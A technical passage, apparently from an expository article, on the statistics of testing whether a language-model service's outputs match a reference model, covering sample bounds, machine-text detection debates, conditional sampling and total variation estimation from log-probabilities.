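| 100 tokens | 10²⁶¹ | 10⁶⁷ |

In practice K is a little above 20, because numerical noise changes which tokens are included from one call to the next. Price, Tian and colleagues found in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) that K stays well below 40. The excess over 20 makes little difference here, since even K = 40 would mean 10⁸² samples for 100 tokens.

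These are worst-case figures, correct up to constant factors, for a reference that makes all the allowed texts about equally likely. They are so large because samples almost never repeat. With 20 equally likely tokens at each of 100 steps, there are about 10¹³⁰ texts, and a billion samples have less than one chance in 10¹¹² of containing the same text twice. A test that only counts occurrences then can't distinguish the reference from a source that never uses a randomly chosen half of the possible texts, because in both cases each sampled text almost certainly appears only once.

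A tester with the reference model can use the probability it assigns to each text, as well as counting texts. These probabilities add nothing if all texts are equally likely under the reference. Otherwise, they expose many other sources, such as one running at a lower temperature, whose texts are more probable on average than the reference's own. But the bound also has to cover a source constructed by pairing texts of nearly equal probability and making one text in each pair, chosen at random, more likely than the other. Such a source has almost exactly the same average log-probability, length and word frequencies as the reference. A cheaper substitute model is very unlikely to differ from the reference only in this way, which is one reason practical tests can succeed with a few hundred outputs.

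### References with few likely texts

Valiant and Valiant's instance-optimal bound replaces √k with the 2/3-norm of the reference, which measures how widely its probability is spread. If the reference divides its probability evenly among 2^B texts, its output has an *entropy* of B bits and the norm is 2^(B/2), however many other texts the vocabulary allows. At ε = 0.1, the test needs about 3,200 samples for an entropy of 10 bits, about 100,000 for 20 bits, and about 10¹⁷ for 100 bits. Adding two bits doubles the number of samples.

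Testing long outputs can therefore take far fewer samples if each token is highly predictable. Suppose that at each of 100 positions one token has probability 0.99 and 19 others share the rest equally. The most likely text then makes up 37% of all replies. After the deletions that the bound allows, the 2/3-norm is about 15,000, which gives roughly 1.5 million samples instead of 10⁶⁷. If the leading token's probability is 0.9 instead, the number rises above 10¹⁵, because even with one likely token at each position, the probability is spread over an enormous number of texts once a reply is a paragraph long.

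A buyer can keep the entropy low enough for an ordinary identity test by asking questions with one-word answers or setting the temperature close to zero. The result is then narrower, because a service that passes the test on one-word answers could still use another model for essays.

### How small differences accumulate

Length has the opposite effect when the difference between two models persists from token to token. The Hellinger distance shows this most clearly, because the overlap between two distributions, 1 − H², multiplies over independent tokens. If each token has a squared Hellinger distance of h², a text of n tokens has

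H² = 1 − (1 − h²)ⁿ.

With h² = 0.001, a single token provides almost no evidence. For a 1,000-token reply, H² is 0.63, and five such replies bring the sum of a likelihood-ratio test's two error rates below 1%. A tester who collected single tokens would need about 4,600 of them, which is roughly the same amount of text but takes far more requests, and that matters if the service limits requests.

In real text, each token depends on the ones before it. The formula still gives a lower bound on H² if the two models' next-token distributions are at least h² apart after every possible sequence of earlier tokens, because each new token then multiplies the overlap by at most 1 − h². If the models differ only in rare contexts, such as after the opening of a legal citation, most of the text adds no evidence.

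Price and colleagues point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens, but TV does not add up this way. Both pairs of coins compared earlier have a TV of 0.1 for one toss. After 100 tosses, the TV is about 0.68 for the pair that lands heads 45% and 55% of the time, and above 0.999 for the pair that lands heads 0% and 10% of the time.

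There is also a limit to how far the TV can grow with reply length if the provider chooses which model answers separately for each request. If it substitutes another model on 10% of requests, the TV is at most 0.1 however long the replies are. Long replies still greatly reduce the number of requests needed, because they make each substituted reply recognizable. If the two models almost never produce the same text, the buyer needs only one reply from the substitute model, and 44 requests give a 99% chance of seeing one. With the two-word replies of the weather example, detecting the same 10% substitution took about 12,000 requests.

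These calculations assume that the buyer knows the substitute and can compute its probabilities. Without that knowledge, a persistent difference is easier to detect in longer outputs, but ruling out arbitrary differences becomes harder. A substitute's long outputs may be almost completely distinguishable from the model's in principle, but a test that has to work against every such substitute still needs an astronomical number of samples.

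### The 2023 dispute over detecting machine-written text

The effect of length was at the center of a dispute about a related problem, telling machine-written text from human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling on the performance of any detector. They measured performance by the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random machine text than to a random human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If TV is the distance between the two distributions of text, then

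AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

A detector flags every text whose score is above some threshold. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the machine and human distributions give to any event, so the share of machine texts flagged can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV. The machine share also can't exceed 1. The AUROC is the area under the curve of the machine share plotted against the human share, and the right-hand side above is the area under the highest curve these limits allow, which proves the bound. At a TV of 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

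The pessimistic conclusion also requires TV to shrink as models improve, and the evidence for this is weaker. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks on artificial three-token strings, for which they could compute TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group, and compared GPT-2's output with web text. The estimated TV fell as GPT-2 grew, at every text length they tried. But replacing tokens with groups can lower TV and cannot raise it, so the TV between the original texts could have stayed high while the estimate fell.

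Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with, for example all the posts from a social media account. If each text has a TV of δ > 0, the TV between two collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast. The paper concludes that an AUROC of A takes on the order of

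(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − A))

texts. To prove it, they pick an event whose probability differs by δ between the two sources, count how often it happens, and set a threshold halfway between the two expected counts. The buyer who counted "very warm" replies in the weather example used the same method.

The proof mistakenly treats the upper bound on AUROC as the value that the best detector reaches. For one toss of the coins with 45% and 55% heads, the bound is 0.595, but the best detector reaches only 0.55. This can be fixed, because the best AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2, and using that value gives the same formula with a constant of 2. The theorem is also stated as if its number of texts were necessary, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. Reaching an AUROC of 0.99 takes about 270 tosses with the 45% and 55% coins, but only 38 with the 0% and 10% coins.

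The paper's experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. On news articles and Wikipedia passages, existing detectors improved from an AUROC of about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the text grew longer. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect than shorter ones. Two other results look inflated. The estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences, based on 500 human and 500 machine passages. In samples that small, hardly any six-word sequence appears twice, so even two sets of passages from the same source would look very different. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width, doubling the evidence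 would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the setup probably contributed.

In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues replied that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in a document are correlated, and a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment several times. Chakraborty and colleagues have a theorem for dependent texts, in which the texts are divided into groups, each with a correlation ρ. But its proof works only if the correlations are small compared with δ. For groups of ten texts and δ = 0.1, ρ must be below about 0.056. Above that value, the theorem guarantees nothing, however many texts the detector is given.

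Evidence still accumulates when tokens are correlated, because the overlap between two models shrinks at every token on which they still differ given the text so far. A more serious problem is a difference that disappears once the detector accounts for the author's style. If a model writes exactly like a particular person, the TV between them is zero at every length, so a detector must either flag that person's own writing or miss the model's. Paraphrasing can also help a model's text avoid detection. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased machine-written news passages of about 300 tokens, and the share that one OpenAI detector detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 100% to 60%.

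A survey from later that year, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), agrees with the optimists and argues that the ceiling ignores the length and number of texts. This is not quite fair, because the ceiling applies to whatever the detector observes, whether a sentence or a hundred essays, as long as TV is measured for that same observation. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains more carefully that TV limits what a detector can do with a given observation, and that a longer text may have a higher TV. The two theorems are therefore compatible. The two sides disagree about how close models come to human writing and how much of the remaining difference persists through a document, and neither theorem can settle those questions.

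A buyer auditing a paid model service is in a better position than the teacher because the buyer can send many separate requests and has access to the reference model's probabilities, whereas nobody can compute the probability that a human would write a given essay. But Chakraborty and colleagues' formula contains no k because it assumes that both distributions are known, so a buyer who doesn't know the substitute model can't use the formula to avoid the √k bound.

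### What structure saves

The √k bound applies when the source can be any distribution over texts. If the tester can assume that the source has a simple structure, it needs far fewer samples.

The simplest case is a *product distribution*, in which every token is independent of the others. Daskalakis and Pan (2017) and Canonne, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) showed that checking such a source against a known reference takes on the order of √n/ε² samples when each of the n positions has two possible values. For 100 positions and ε = 0.1, this is 1,000 samples, compared with 10¹⁷ without assuming independence. The tester compares the frequency of each value at each position with the reference and adds up the squared deviations, after subtracting the amount expected by chance. The sum has about n terms instead of 2ⁿ, so its noise grows only with √n. With 20 possible tokens at each position,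 the same reasoning gives √(20n)/ε², or about 4,500 samples for 100 tokens.

Words in a text depend on each other, so a tester who assumes a product distribution can miss large differences. In the weather example, the reference model writes "very" in 70% of replies and "warm" in 71%. A source that chose the two words independently with those probabilities would write "very warm" in about half of its replies instead of 56%, and its TV from the reference would be 0.126. A test that checks each position separately would never detect this difference, because each word is as frequent as in the reference.

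A *Bayesian network* allows some dependence, with each token depending directly on at most d earlier ones. Daskalakis and Pan proved that the squared Hellinger distance between two networks with the same structure is at most the sum of the distances on small groups, each made up of one token and the tokens it depends on. If two networks are far apart, at least one small group must therefore differ noticeably, and the tester can check the groups one by one. Comparing two unknown networks takes about

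K^(3(d+1)/4) · n/ε²

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 values per token, 100 tokens and ε = 0.1, this is about 900,000 samples for d = 1 and 5 × 10¹⁴ for d = 10. In a language model any token can depend on all the earlier ones, which brings back an exponential cost.

A *Markov chain* moves from state to state, with each step depending only on the current state. The tester may not need separate samples, because a single long run revisits the same states many times. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin studied this in 2018 for symmetric chains, in which a step from a to b is as likely as one from b to a. Their distance is based on how fast the overlap between runs of the two chains shrinks as the runs get longer. It equals 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries √(pᵢⱼ·qᵢⱼ), where pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ are the two chains' probabilities of moving from state i to state j. This distance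 corresponds to h² in the formula for independent tokens. If the reference chain reaches all of its s states within roughly s steps, a run of about s/ε steps is enough, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is now measured in this distance.

Symmetry is a poor assumption for language, since "York" often follows "New" but "New" rarely follows "York". Wolfer and Kontorovich later removed this assumption and showed that the run length needed depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the reference chain and how often the chain visits its rarest state. A language model with a fixed context window is technically a Markov chain, but its state is the entire contents of the window. The number of states is therefore again on the order of mⁿ, and a run never returns to most of them.

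### Strings of unbounded length

All these results assume text of a fixed length. When a model can stop at any point, the number of possible strings, k, is infinite. In *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025) handle this by truncation, for references that a weighted automaton can generate. The tester picks a length θ such that the reference puts less than ε/3 of its probability on longer strings. It then discards samples longer than θ and runs a tolerant test on the rest, with k now about m^(θ+1).

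Suppose the automaton adds a symbol at each step and stops with probability 0.1. Then θ is 33 at ε = 0.1. An alphabet of only two symbols gives about 17 billion strings up to that length, and the paper's formula, √k/ε² + k/log k, gives more than 700 million samples. If the automaton instead stops with probability 0.01, strings average 100 symbols, θ rises to 339, and the test needs too many samples to be practical even with two symbols.

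Assuming that the source is an automaton does little by itself to reduce the number of samples needed. Agarwal and colleagues prove that mixtures of very simple automata can approximate any distribution over strings, including the hard cases behind the √k bound, so the assumption excludes almost no distributions. The method works only because long strings are rare under the reference.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* applies the same procedure to language models, but its stated guarantee is impossible. Both papers measure distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the TV. Under the October 2026 paper's definition, the test must accept every source closer than ε and reject every source farther than ε, with no gap between them. This fails for the same reason that exact equality is impossible to test. For any given number of samples, two sources can lie just inside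 and just outside the boundary and be too close together to tell apart, yet the test must accept one and reject the other. The standard definition of tolerant testing, as Canonne gives it, avoids this by leaving a gap between the two thresholds in which any answer is valid. The 2025 paper initially includes a gap, accepting below ε and rejecting above 5ε/3, but its main theorem omits it.

The October proof has an error in the case of a source closer than ε. Strings longer than θ contribute at most 2ε/3 to the distance, but it doesn't follow that the shorter ones contribute less than ε/3. The long strings may contribute nothing, in which case the short ones can account for almost all of ε. The tolerant test inside the procedure has no guarantee for distances between ε/3 and ε. The argument does support rejection beyond roughly 5ε/3 and acceptance within ε/3, provided the source's long strings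 are clearly rarer than the cutoff. Without that margin, the procedure can reject even an exact match. If the reference puts just under ε/3 of its probability on long strings, the observed share will exceed the limit by chance about half the time.

The October paper's formula for θ also mistakenly uses one minus the automaton's growth rate instead of the rate itself. For the automaton that stops with probability 0.01, the formula gives a length of 1 instead of 339, which would discard nearly every sample. The paper does not test the method on a real transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

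A tester who only wants to check for an exact match can use a simpler method. The tester chooses θ so that the reference puts at most ε/4 of its probability on strings longer than θ, and treats all of those strings as one outcome. Merging them lowers the TV by at most ε/4, and an honest source still matches the reference exactly. An ordinary identity test then works with on the order of √k/ε² samples. In the two-symbol example with a stopping probability of 0.1, the stricter cutoff raises θ to 36, and the test needs about 37 million samples. The number of samples needed depends on the number of likely strings, as it does for texts of fixed length, so the infinite number of possible strings is not a serious difficulty in itself.

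### Distances that take similarity into account

TV doesn't depend on how similar two texts are, so a one-comma difference counts as much as a completely different text. Goldreich and Ron (2023), in *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects*, propose a distance that takes similarity into account. The difference between two strings of equal length is the fraction of positions at which they differ. One distribution can be turned into another by moving probability between strings. Moving probability p between strings that differ in a fraction f of their positions adds p·f to a total, and the distance between the distributions is the smallest possible total. This is called an *earth mover's distance*, and it is never larger than TV. If one service always returns a certain 100-token text and another always returns the same text with one token changed, the TV is 1 but the earth mover's distance is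 0.01.

The model also counts the positions a tester reads, rather than the samples. Goldreich and Ron have in mind data such as DNA sequences, which are so long that a tester would rather look at selected positions than read each sequence in full. Testing whether two unknown distributions on at most k strings are equal takes about k^(2/3)/ε³ reads, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million strings and ε = 0.1, that is about 10 million reads, whether each string has a thousand symbols or a billion. But testing whether a source is uniform on some unknown set of k strings takes nearly k reads, although k^(2/3) samples are enough for a tester who reads them in full.

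With this distance, some of the sources that make the √k bound so high no longer count as far from the reference. For example, if the reference produces 100 tokens with two equally likely values each, a source that draws uniformly from a random half of the possible texts has a TV of ½ from the reference. But almost every missing text differs by only one token from texts the source does produce, so the earth mover's distance is only about 0.005. A tester with ε = 0.1 does not need to detect this source.

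The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the length of the text, though with a smaller exponent. A source that produces only 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ texts, again chosen at random, is at a distance of about 0.12 from the reference, because a typical text differs from the nearest one the source produces at about 12 positions. The source's samples still look like the reference's until a text repeats, which takes around 34 million samples.

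Comparing texts position by position also works poorly for language, because one extra word at the start of a reply shifts everything after it and makes two nearly identical replies look completely different. Goldreich and Ron note that their framework allows other measures, such as the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one string into the other. Neither measure reflects meaning, since adding the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse an answer.

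## What next-token queries and log-probabilities save

A tester who only collects finished texts cannot influence which texts the source produces. Many model interfaces also accept prefix queries, in which the tester chooses how a text begins, or return log-probabilities. With either option, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with text length.

Theorists study prefix queries in a more general form called *conditional sampling*. The tester names a set S of outcomes and receives a sample from the source restricted to S. Each outcome i in S then has probability P(i)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of the set. In the weather example, a tester could restrict the replies to those that begin with "quite". The reference model would then produce "quite warm" 50% of the time, and the substitute 40%.

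### Forcing outcomes to repeat

Two groups independently introduced conditional sampling. One of them, Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2018), illustrates it in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* with a lottery machine that may not pick its numbered balls fairly. An inspector needs on the order of √k draws to check the machine if all k balls must be loaded every time, but the number of draws doesn't depend on k if the inspector can load a few chosen balls at a time and each ball's chances depend only on its own physical characteristics. (Sourav Chakraborty is not the Chakraborty in the dispute over detectors.)

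The same method works on the sources that are hardest to detect with ordinary samples. Suppose again that a source uses only half of the k outcomes, chosen at random. The tester draws seven outcomes from the source and pairs each with an outcome picked at random from the full list. For each pair, the tester requests ten samples restricted to those two outcomes. A uniform source returns both about equally often. In about half of the pairs, the randomly picked outcome is one that the altered source never uses, so all ten samples are the outcome drawn from the source. A tester who flags the source if any pair gives this result has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.7% and a miss rate of at most 0.8%.

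The test takes 77 queries, whether the number of possible outcomes, k, is a million or 20¹⁰⁰. Without conditioning, the tester has to wait for an outcome to repeat, which takes on the order of 1,000 samples for the smaller k and 10⁶⁵ for the larger. Conditioning lets the tester restrict samples to a set so small that outcomes have to repeat.

Paninski's harder source gives half of the outcomes probability (1 + 2ε)/k and the other half (1 − 2ε)/k. Testing it takes more queries, but again the number does not grow with k. About half of the tester's pairs contain one outcome of each kind. At ε = 0.1, samples restricted to such a pair return the more likely outcome 60% of the time instead of 50%, so several hundred requests per pair are enough.

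*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2015) extends this to every source that is ε-far from uniform. Outcomes noticeably more likely than 1/k must hold a share of the source's probability proportional to ε, so on the order of 1/ε samples will include one. Outcomes noticeably less likely than 1/k make up a similar share of the list, so on the order of 1/ε random picks from the list will include one. Comparing every sample with every pick takes 1/ε² queries for each of 1/ε² pairs, or 1/ε⁴ in total. A more careful version needs only about 1/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no test can use fewer, even if it can query sets of any size. Chakraborty and colleagues start from the same observation, but put all the samples and picks into one small set and run an ordinary identity test on it.

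### Identity and equivalence under conditioning

Comparing pairs works less well when the reference is not uniform. If one outcome should be 10,000 times as likely as another, samples restricted to the two will hardly ever return the rarer one. Canonne and colleagues prove that with pairs alone, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as √(log k / log log k). Larger sets remove this problem because the tester can use the reference to find sets of comparable weight. For example, it can compare an outcome of probability 0.01 with a set of 100 outcomes with probability 0.0001 each. Their identity test needs about 1/ε⁴ queries for any reference and any k. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) gives a later figure of about 1/ε².

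When both sources are unknown, the tester doesn't know in advance which sets have comparable weight. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2025), in *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model*, find such sets by trial and error. To estimate the probability of an outcome x, the tester considers the outcomes that are at most slightly more likely than x and includes each one in a set with probability α. If α is too large, the set far outweighs x, and if it is too small, x far outweighs the set. The right α could be anywhere on a scale with about log k steps, which a binary search covers in about log log k comparisons.

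The table leaves out constants and logarithms of 1/ε.

| Task | Ordinary samples | Conditioning on any set |
|---|---|---|
| Identity testing | √k/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Equivalence testing | max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²) | (log log k)/ε + 1/ε⁵ |
| Estimating the TV between two unknown sources | k/(ε² log k) | (log log k)/ε² + 1/ε⁷ |

Equivalence testing must depend somewhat on k, since other researchers have proved a lower bound of nearly log log k. With conditioning, identity testing has no such dependence, but the difference is tiny in practice because log log k is only about 9 for 20¹⁰⁰ texts. Conditioning also greatly reduces the number of samples needed for tolerance. Adar and colleagues point out that it is unusual for estimating a distance to depend on k in almost the same way as testing for equality.

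The powers of 1/ε matter more than k here. At ε = 0.1, the term 1/ε⁷ is already 10 million. An earlier method by Canonne and colleagues estimates the distance from uniform using only pairs, and the number of queries doesn't depend on k. But it takes about 1/ε²⁰ queries, or 10²⁰ at ε = 0.1, far more than an ordinary tester needs for a million outcomes. Conditioning also doesn't help with every question. Chakraborty and colleagues construct properties of distributions for which any test needs on the order of k conditional samples.

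### Conditions that suit strings

No model service lets a user restrict the answer to an arbitrary set of texts while keeping the original proportions. Researchers have therefore studied conditions that are easier to meet. Adar (2026), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, describes several of them:

- **Subcube conditions** restrict the tokens at some positions and leave the others free, much as a database query selects the rows with given values in certain columns.
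- **Coordinate conditions** fix every token except one.
- **Prefix conditions** fix the first few tokens and leave the rest free.

A language model writes from left to right, so a tester can easily sample text that follows a given prefix. Sampling is much harder when a later token is also fixed. To sample the third word of a sentence given all the others, a tester would have to compare how probable the whole sentence is with each possible third word in place.

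With two possible values at each of n positions, testing uniformity takes about √n/ε² subcube samples, or 1,000 for n = 100 and ε = 0.1. The test for product distributions needs the same order of ordinary samples, but only by assuming that the tokens are independent. Prefix conditions are less powerful than subcube conditions. Texts with the same beginning form an interval in an alphabetical list of all texts. Canonne and colleagues prove that a uniformity test limited to intervals needs at least on the order of log k / log log k queries, which is n / log n for binary strings. The number of prefix queries must therefore grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

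### Changing one token at a time

Coordinate conditional queries, which redraw one token while keeping the others fixed, allow efficient identity tests if the reference has the right structure. The tester takes texts from the source, has the source redraw tokens at random positions, and compares the redrawn tokens with the reference's probabilities. This test can detect a difference only if the difference appears in the probabilities of single tokens given the rest of the text.

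Blanca, Chen, Štefankovič and Vigoda gave such a test for references with a property called *approximate tensorization of entropy*. This property means that any source's total difference from the reference is at most a constant c times the sum of its average differences at single positions. For independent tokens, c = 1. The test needs about c·n/ε queries, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the vocabulary and on how rare individual tokens can be. Here ε is a Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than a TV distance.

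The property fails for simple mixtures. Suppose a reference model writes half of its replies in English and half in French, and a service writes the same English replies but never any French. The total variation distance between the two is ½. But when all the words of a reply except one are fixed, they reveal its language, and the service redraws the missing word from the same distribution as the reference model, so the coordinate test doesn't detect the difference.

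Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy*, drop the requirement that the whole reference has the property. They assume instead that the reference is a mixture of a limited number g of components that each have it. The reference must also satisfy a balance condition, which limits how small its token probabilities can be. Their test checks single tokens as before, and it also uses whole texts from the source to check that the components appear in the right proportions. In the example, the missing French replies would be obvious. The number of queries is about

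c·n·√m/ε + √g·log(1/ρ*)/ε,

ignoring some logarithms, where ρ* is the smallest share of any component.

For texts of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 20, a TV of 0.1 guarantees a divergence of at least 0.02, so the first term is about 110,000 times c. That looks manageable, but applying the result to a language model would require knowing c and finding the components. Real text has topics, styles and facts that carry through a whole document, and each could split the mixture further. Gay and colleagues have in mind physical systems in which an experimenter sets the state of every particle and watches one change.

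### Whose probabilities matter

The √k lower bound still applies when the tester can read the reference's probabilities, because identity testing already assumes that the tester knows them. In Paninski's construction, these probabilities are all 1/k, so knowing them does not help the tester find which outcomes are more likely under the source.

The source's own probabilities do reveal it. A tester who looks up any single outcome finds (1 + 2ε)/k or (1 − 2ε)/k instead of 1/k, and is finished after one query. If P is the reference and Q the source, and the tester can read both, the TV is an ordinary average:

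TV(P, Q) = average over texts x drawn from Q of max(0, 1 − P(x)/Q(x)).

In the weather example, "very warm" contributes 0, because the reference model is more likely to write it than the substitute is. The other replies contribute 0.30, 0.25 and 0.50. The substitute writes them with probabilities 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, so the average is 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.26, which is the TV.

Every contribution lies between 0 and 1, so the number of texts needed to estimate the average does not depend on k. Price and colleagues credit this estimator, which needs about 1/ε² evaluations, to 2014 work by Canonne and Rubinfeld. By a standard inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) texts are enough to estimate the TV to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is 150 texts. The tester can also use the estimate for a tolerant test, accepting any distance below a chosen threshold.

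A buyer with the reference model's weights could do this with 150 ordinary requests if the service returned the log-probability of each token it wrote. The buyer would add up these log-probabilities to get log Q(x) and compute P(x) locally. The method also works when the service uses another model for only a fraction ρ of replies, provided each reply's log-probabilities come from the model that wrote it. Replies from the reference model then contribute zero, so the average is ρ times the distance between the two models. The error in the estimate must be well below ρ, and reducing it to 0.01 requires 15,000 replies.

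This approach is vulnerable because the service reports its own probabilities. A provider could answer with a cheap model, score the reply with the advertised one and return those scores, although running the advertised model on every reply would use up part of the savings. If the buyer can't trust the reported probabilities, only the texts can serve as evidence, and the problem is identity testing again. Even an honest service must report the probabilities its sampler used, after temperature and truncation.

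An intermediate case is a tester who can condition the source but can only read the reference's probabilities. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) studies this case for programs that generate random strings of n bits. Its test sorts strings into about n groups by their probability under the reference, so that probabilities within a group differ by at most a factor of two. It first checks that the source's samples fall into the groups in the right proportions. It then takes one string from each distribution, both in the same group, and samples the source repeatedly with its output restricted to those two strings. Because the reference gives the two strings similar probabilities, the test needs few samples to detect a wrong ratio between them.

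The number of queries grows only linearly with the string length n, whereas an earlier tool could need exponentially many. In experiments on two samplers, the new test used at least 10 times fewer samples on one and 450 times fewer on the other. Even a tester that knows everything about the reference and can compare pairs of strings needs at least about √(n/log n)/η² queries, where η is the total variation distance to be detected, so the number needed still depends on length.

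### Estimating distance from exact probabilities

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* applies these ideas to estimating, to within ε, the TV distance between two language models' distributions over n-token texts. Price and colleagues count every call that takes a prefix and returns one next token or one set of next-token probabilities.

With exact log-probabilities, the tester draws a text from one model and computes its log-probability under both. Drawing an n-token text takes n queries and each of the two evaluations takes another n, so N texts take 3nN queries. Since N is on the order of 1/ε², the total is on the order of n/ε². For n = 500 and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 50,000. With the constants included, a 90% chance of success takes 225,000 queries.

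No method can improve on n/ε² by more than a constant factor. Price and colleagues prove this with two models that write strings of zeros and ones. The opening bits select one of many blocks at random. Within each block, both models then write the same hidden sequence of nearly n bits before the last bit. In some blocks, both models choose the last bit by a fair coin toss, while in the others one model always writes 0 and the other always writes 1. The TV between the models is the fraction of blocks in which their last bits always differ.

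A tester must reach the end of a hidden path to learn which kind of block it is in. Each query reveals only a constant number of bits about the path, so reaching the end takes on the order of n queries. This gives the tester the equivalent of one coin toss. Estimating a coin's bias to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, so the total is on the order of n/ε² queries. The same bound applies to noisy probabilities and prefix samples, which provide no more information.

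### Estimating distance from prefix samples

A tester who can't read the probabilities can estimate them by sampling the next token many times after each prefix. The product of these estimates approximates the probability of the whole text, but their errors accumulate. To estimate the product to within a factor of 1 ± ε, each of the n factors needs a relative variance of about ε²/n, which takes on the order of n/ε² samples. The whole text therefore takes on the order of n²/ε² samples. Adar proves that this is achievable for binary strings and that no method using prefix samples can do better. For a single text of 500 bits at ε = 0.1, n²/ε² is 25 million samples.

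Rare tokens also take many samples, because Kumar and colleagues sample at each position until the token in question has appeared a set number of times. To limit the number of samples, they "tame" one of the distributions by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution, so that no next token has a probability much below ε/n. Each position may still take about n/ε times as many samples as it would for a common token, which brings the total to n³/ε⁵ for binary strings and n³m/ε⁵ for a vocabulary of m tokens.

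Price and colleagues avoid taming by using a different average. A fair coin decides which of the two models writes each text, so that the texts come from an equal mixture of P and Q. Then

TV(P, Q) = average over texts x from the mixture of |P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x)).

In the weather example, the four replies contribute 0.30, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.33, and the mixture produces them with probabilities 0.43, 0.17, 0.175 and 0.225. The average is again 0.26. Errors in the estimates of P(x) and Q(x) now change a text's contribution by at most four times the total error divided by P(x) + Q(x). A text that is rare under both models may still have a large relative error, but the mixture seldom produces it.

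The number of samples needed depends on K, the largest number of different tokens that can appear at any step, rather than on the size of the whole vocabulary. If a token has probability p, one sample gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, with a relative variance of (1 − p)/p. This is very large for rare tokens, but the model writes each token only with probability p. The average over the tokens the model writes is therefore the sum of (1 − p) over all possible tokens, which is at most K − 1.

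Suppose the tester now queries every prefix of a text r times and averages the results. The relative variance is then at most K/r at each position and at most (1 + K/r)ⁿ − 1 over the whole text, which is about nK/r when r is large. Reducing the typical error to ε takes r = nK/ε² repeats per position. Doing this for about 1/ε² texts takes n²K/ε⁴ queries in total. With n = 500, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is a million repeats at each of 500 positions for about 100 texts, or 5 × 10¹⁰ queries.

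### Many rough estimates and a few good ones

A technique called *multilevel Monte Carlo* reduces this to n²K/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Most of the 100 texts are needed to average out the differences between texts, and the tester doesn't need a precise estimate for each one. So the tester makes rough estimates for many texts and corrects their average with a small number of better estimates.

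In the example, the tester might begin with 10,000 repeats per position for 100 texts. The average is biased because the formula is not linear and the estimates inside it are noisy. To correct the bias, the tester takes 50 new texts, estimates each one's contribution twice, once with 10,000 repeats and once with 20,000, and adds the average difference to the first result. The next correction compares 20,000 repeats with 40,000 on 25 texts, and so on, until the last one uses more than a million repeats on a single text.

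Each level needs fewer texts than the one before because it compares two estimates for the same text. As the estimates become more accurate, they become more alike, so their difference varies less from text to text. If the tester used different texts for the two estimates, the ordinary variation between texts would be much larger than the difference. Each level uses half as many texts as the previous one but repeats each text twice as many times, so every level takes about the same number of queries, 5 × 10⁸ in this example.

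The formula n²K/ε² gives the number of queries for one level. Eight levels take about 4 × 10⁹ queries, less than a tenth of what the direct method needs. The proof uses more texts at each level to keep the errors from adding up. The reduction is greater for smaller ε, because the direct method needs 1/ε² times as many queries, while the number of levels grows only logarithmically.

Half a billion queries is still too many for most audits. Each query includes the text written so far, an average of 250 tokens, so the service would have to read about 125 billion tokens. Having the reference model's weights helps only a little. It removes the need to query the reference repeatedly, but the number of queries to the service depends on the errors in the service's probabilities, which remain.

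If the provider chooses a model at random for each request, a finished reply comes entirely from one model, but a text assembled from one-token prefix queries mixes tokens from the advertised model and the substitute. At ρ = 0.1, about 50 tokens of a 500-token text come from the substitute. The differences accumulate along the text, so the estimated TV can be far above the 0.1 limit that applies to finished replies. This makes the substitution easier to detect, unless the provider recognizes one-token requests and always answers them with the advertised model.

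### Noisy probabilities

Log-probabilities from a real server vary slightly from call to call. Price and colleagues describe this noise by its relative variance σ², averaged over the tokens the model would write. They assume that repeated readings are independent and average out to the true probabilities. The same method then takes about

(n + n²σ²)/ε²

queries, ignoring logarithms. With σ = 0 this is the cost for exact probabilities. A sampled token is also a very noisy reading of the probabilities, with σ² just below K, so the formula covers prefix samples too.

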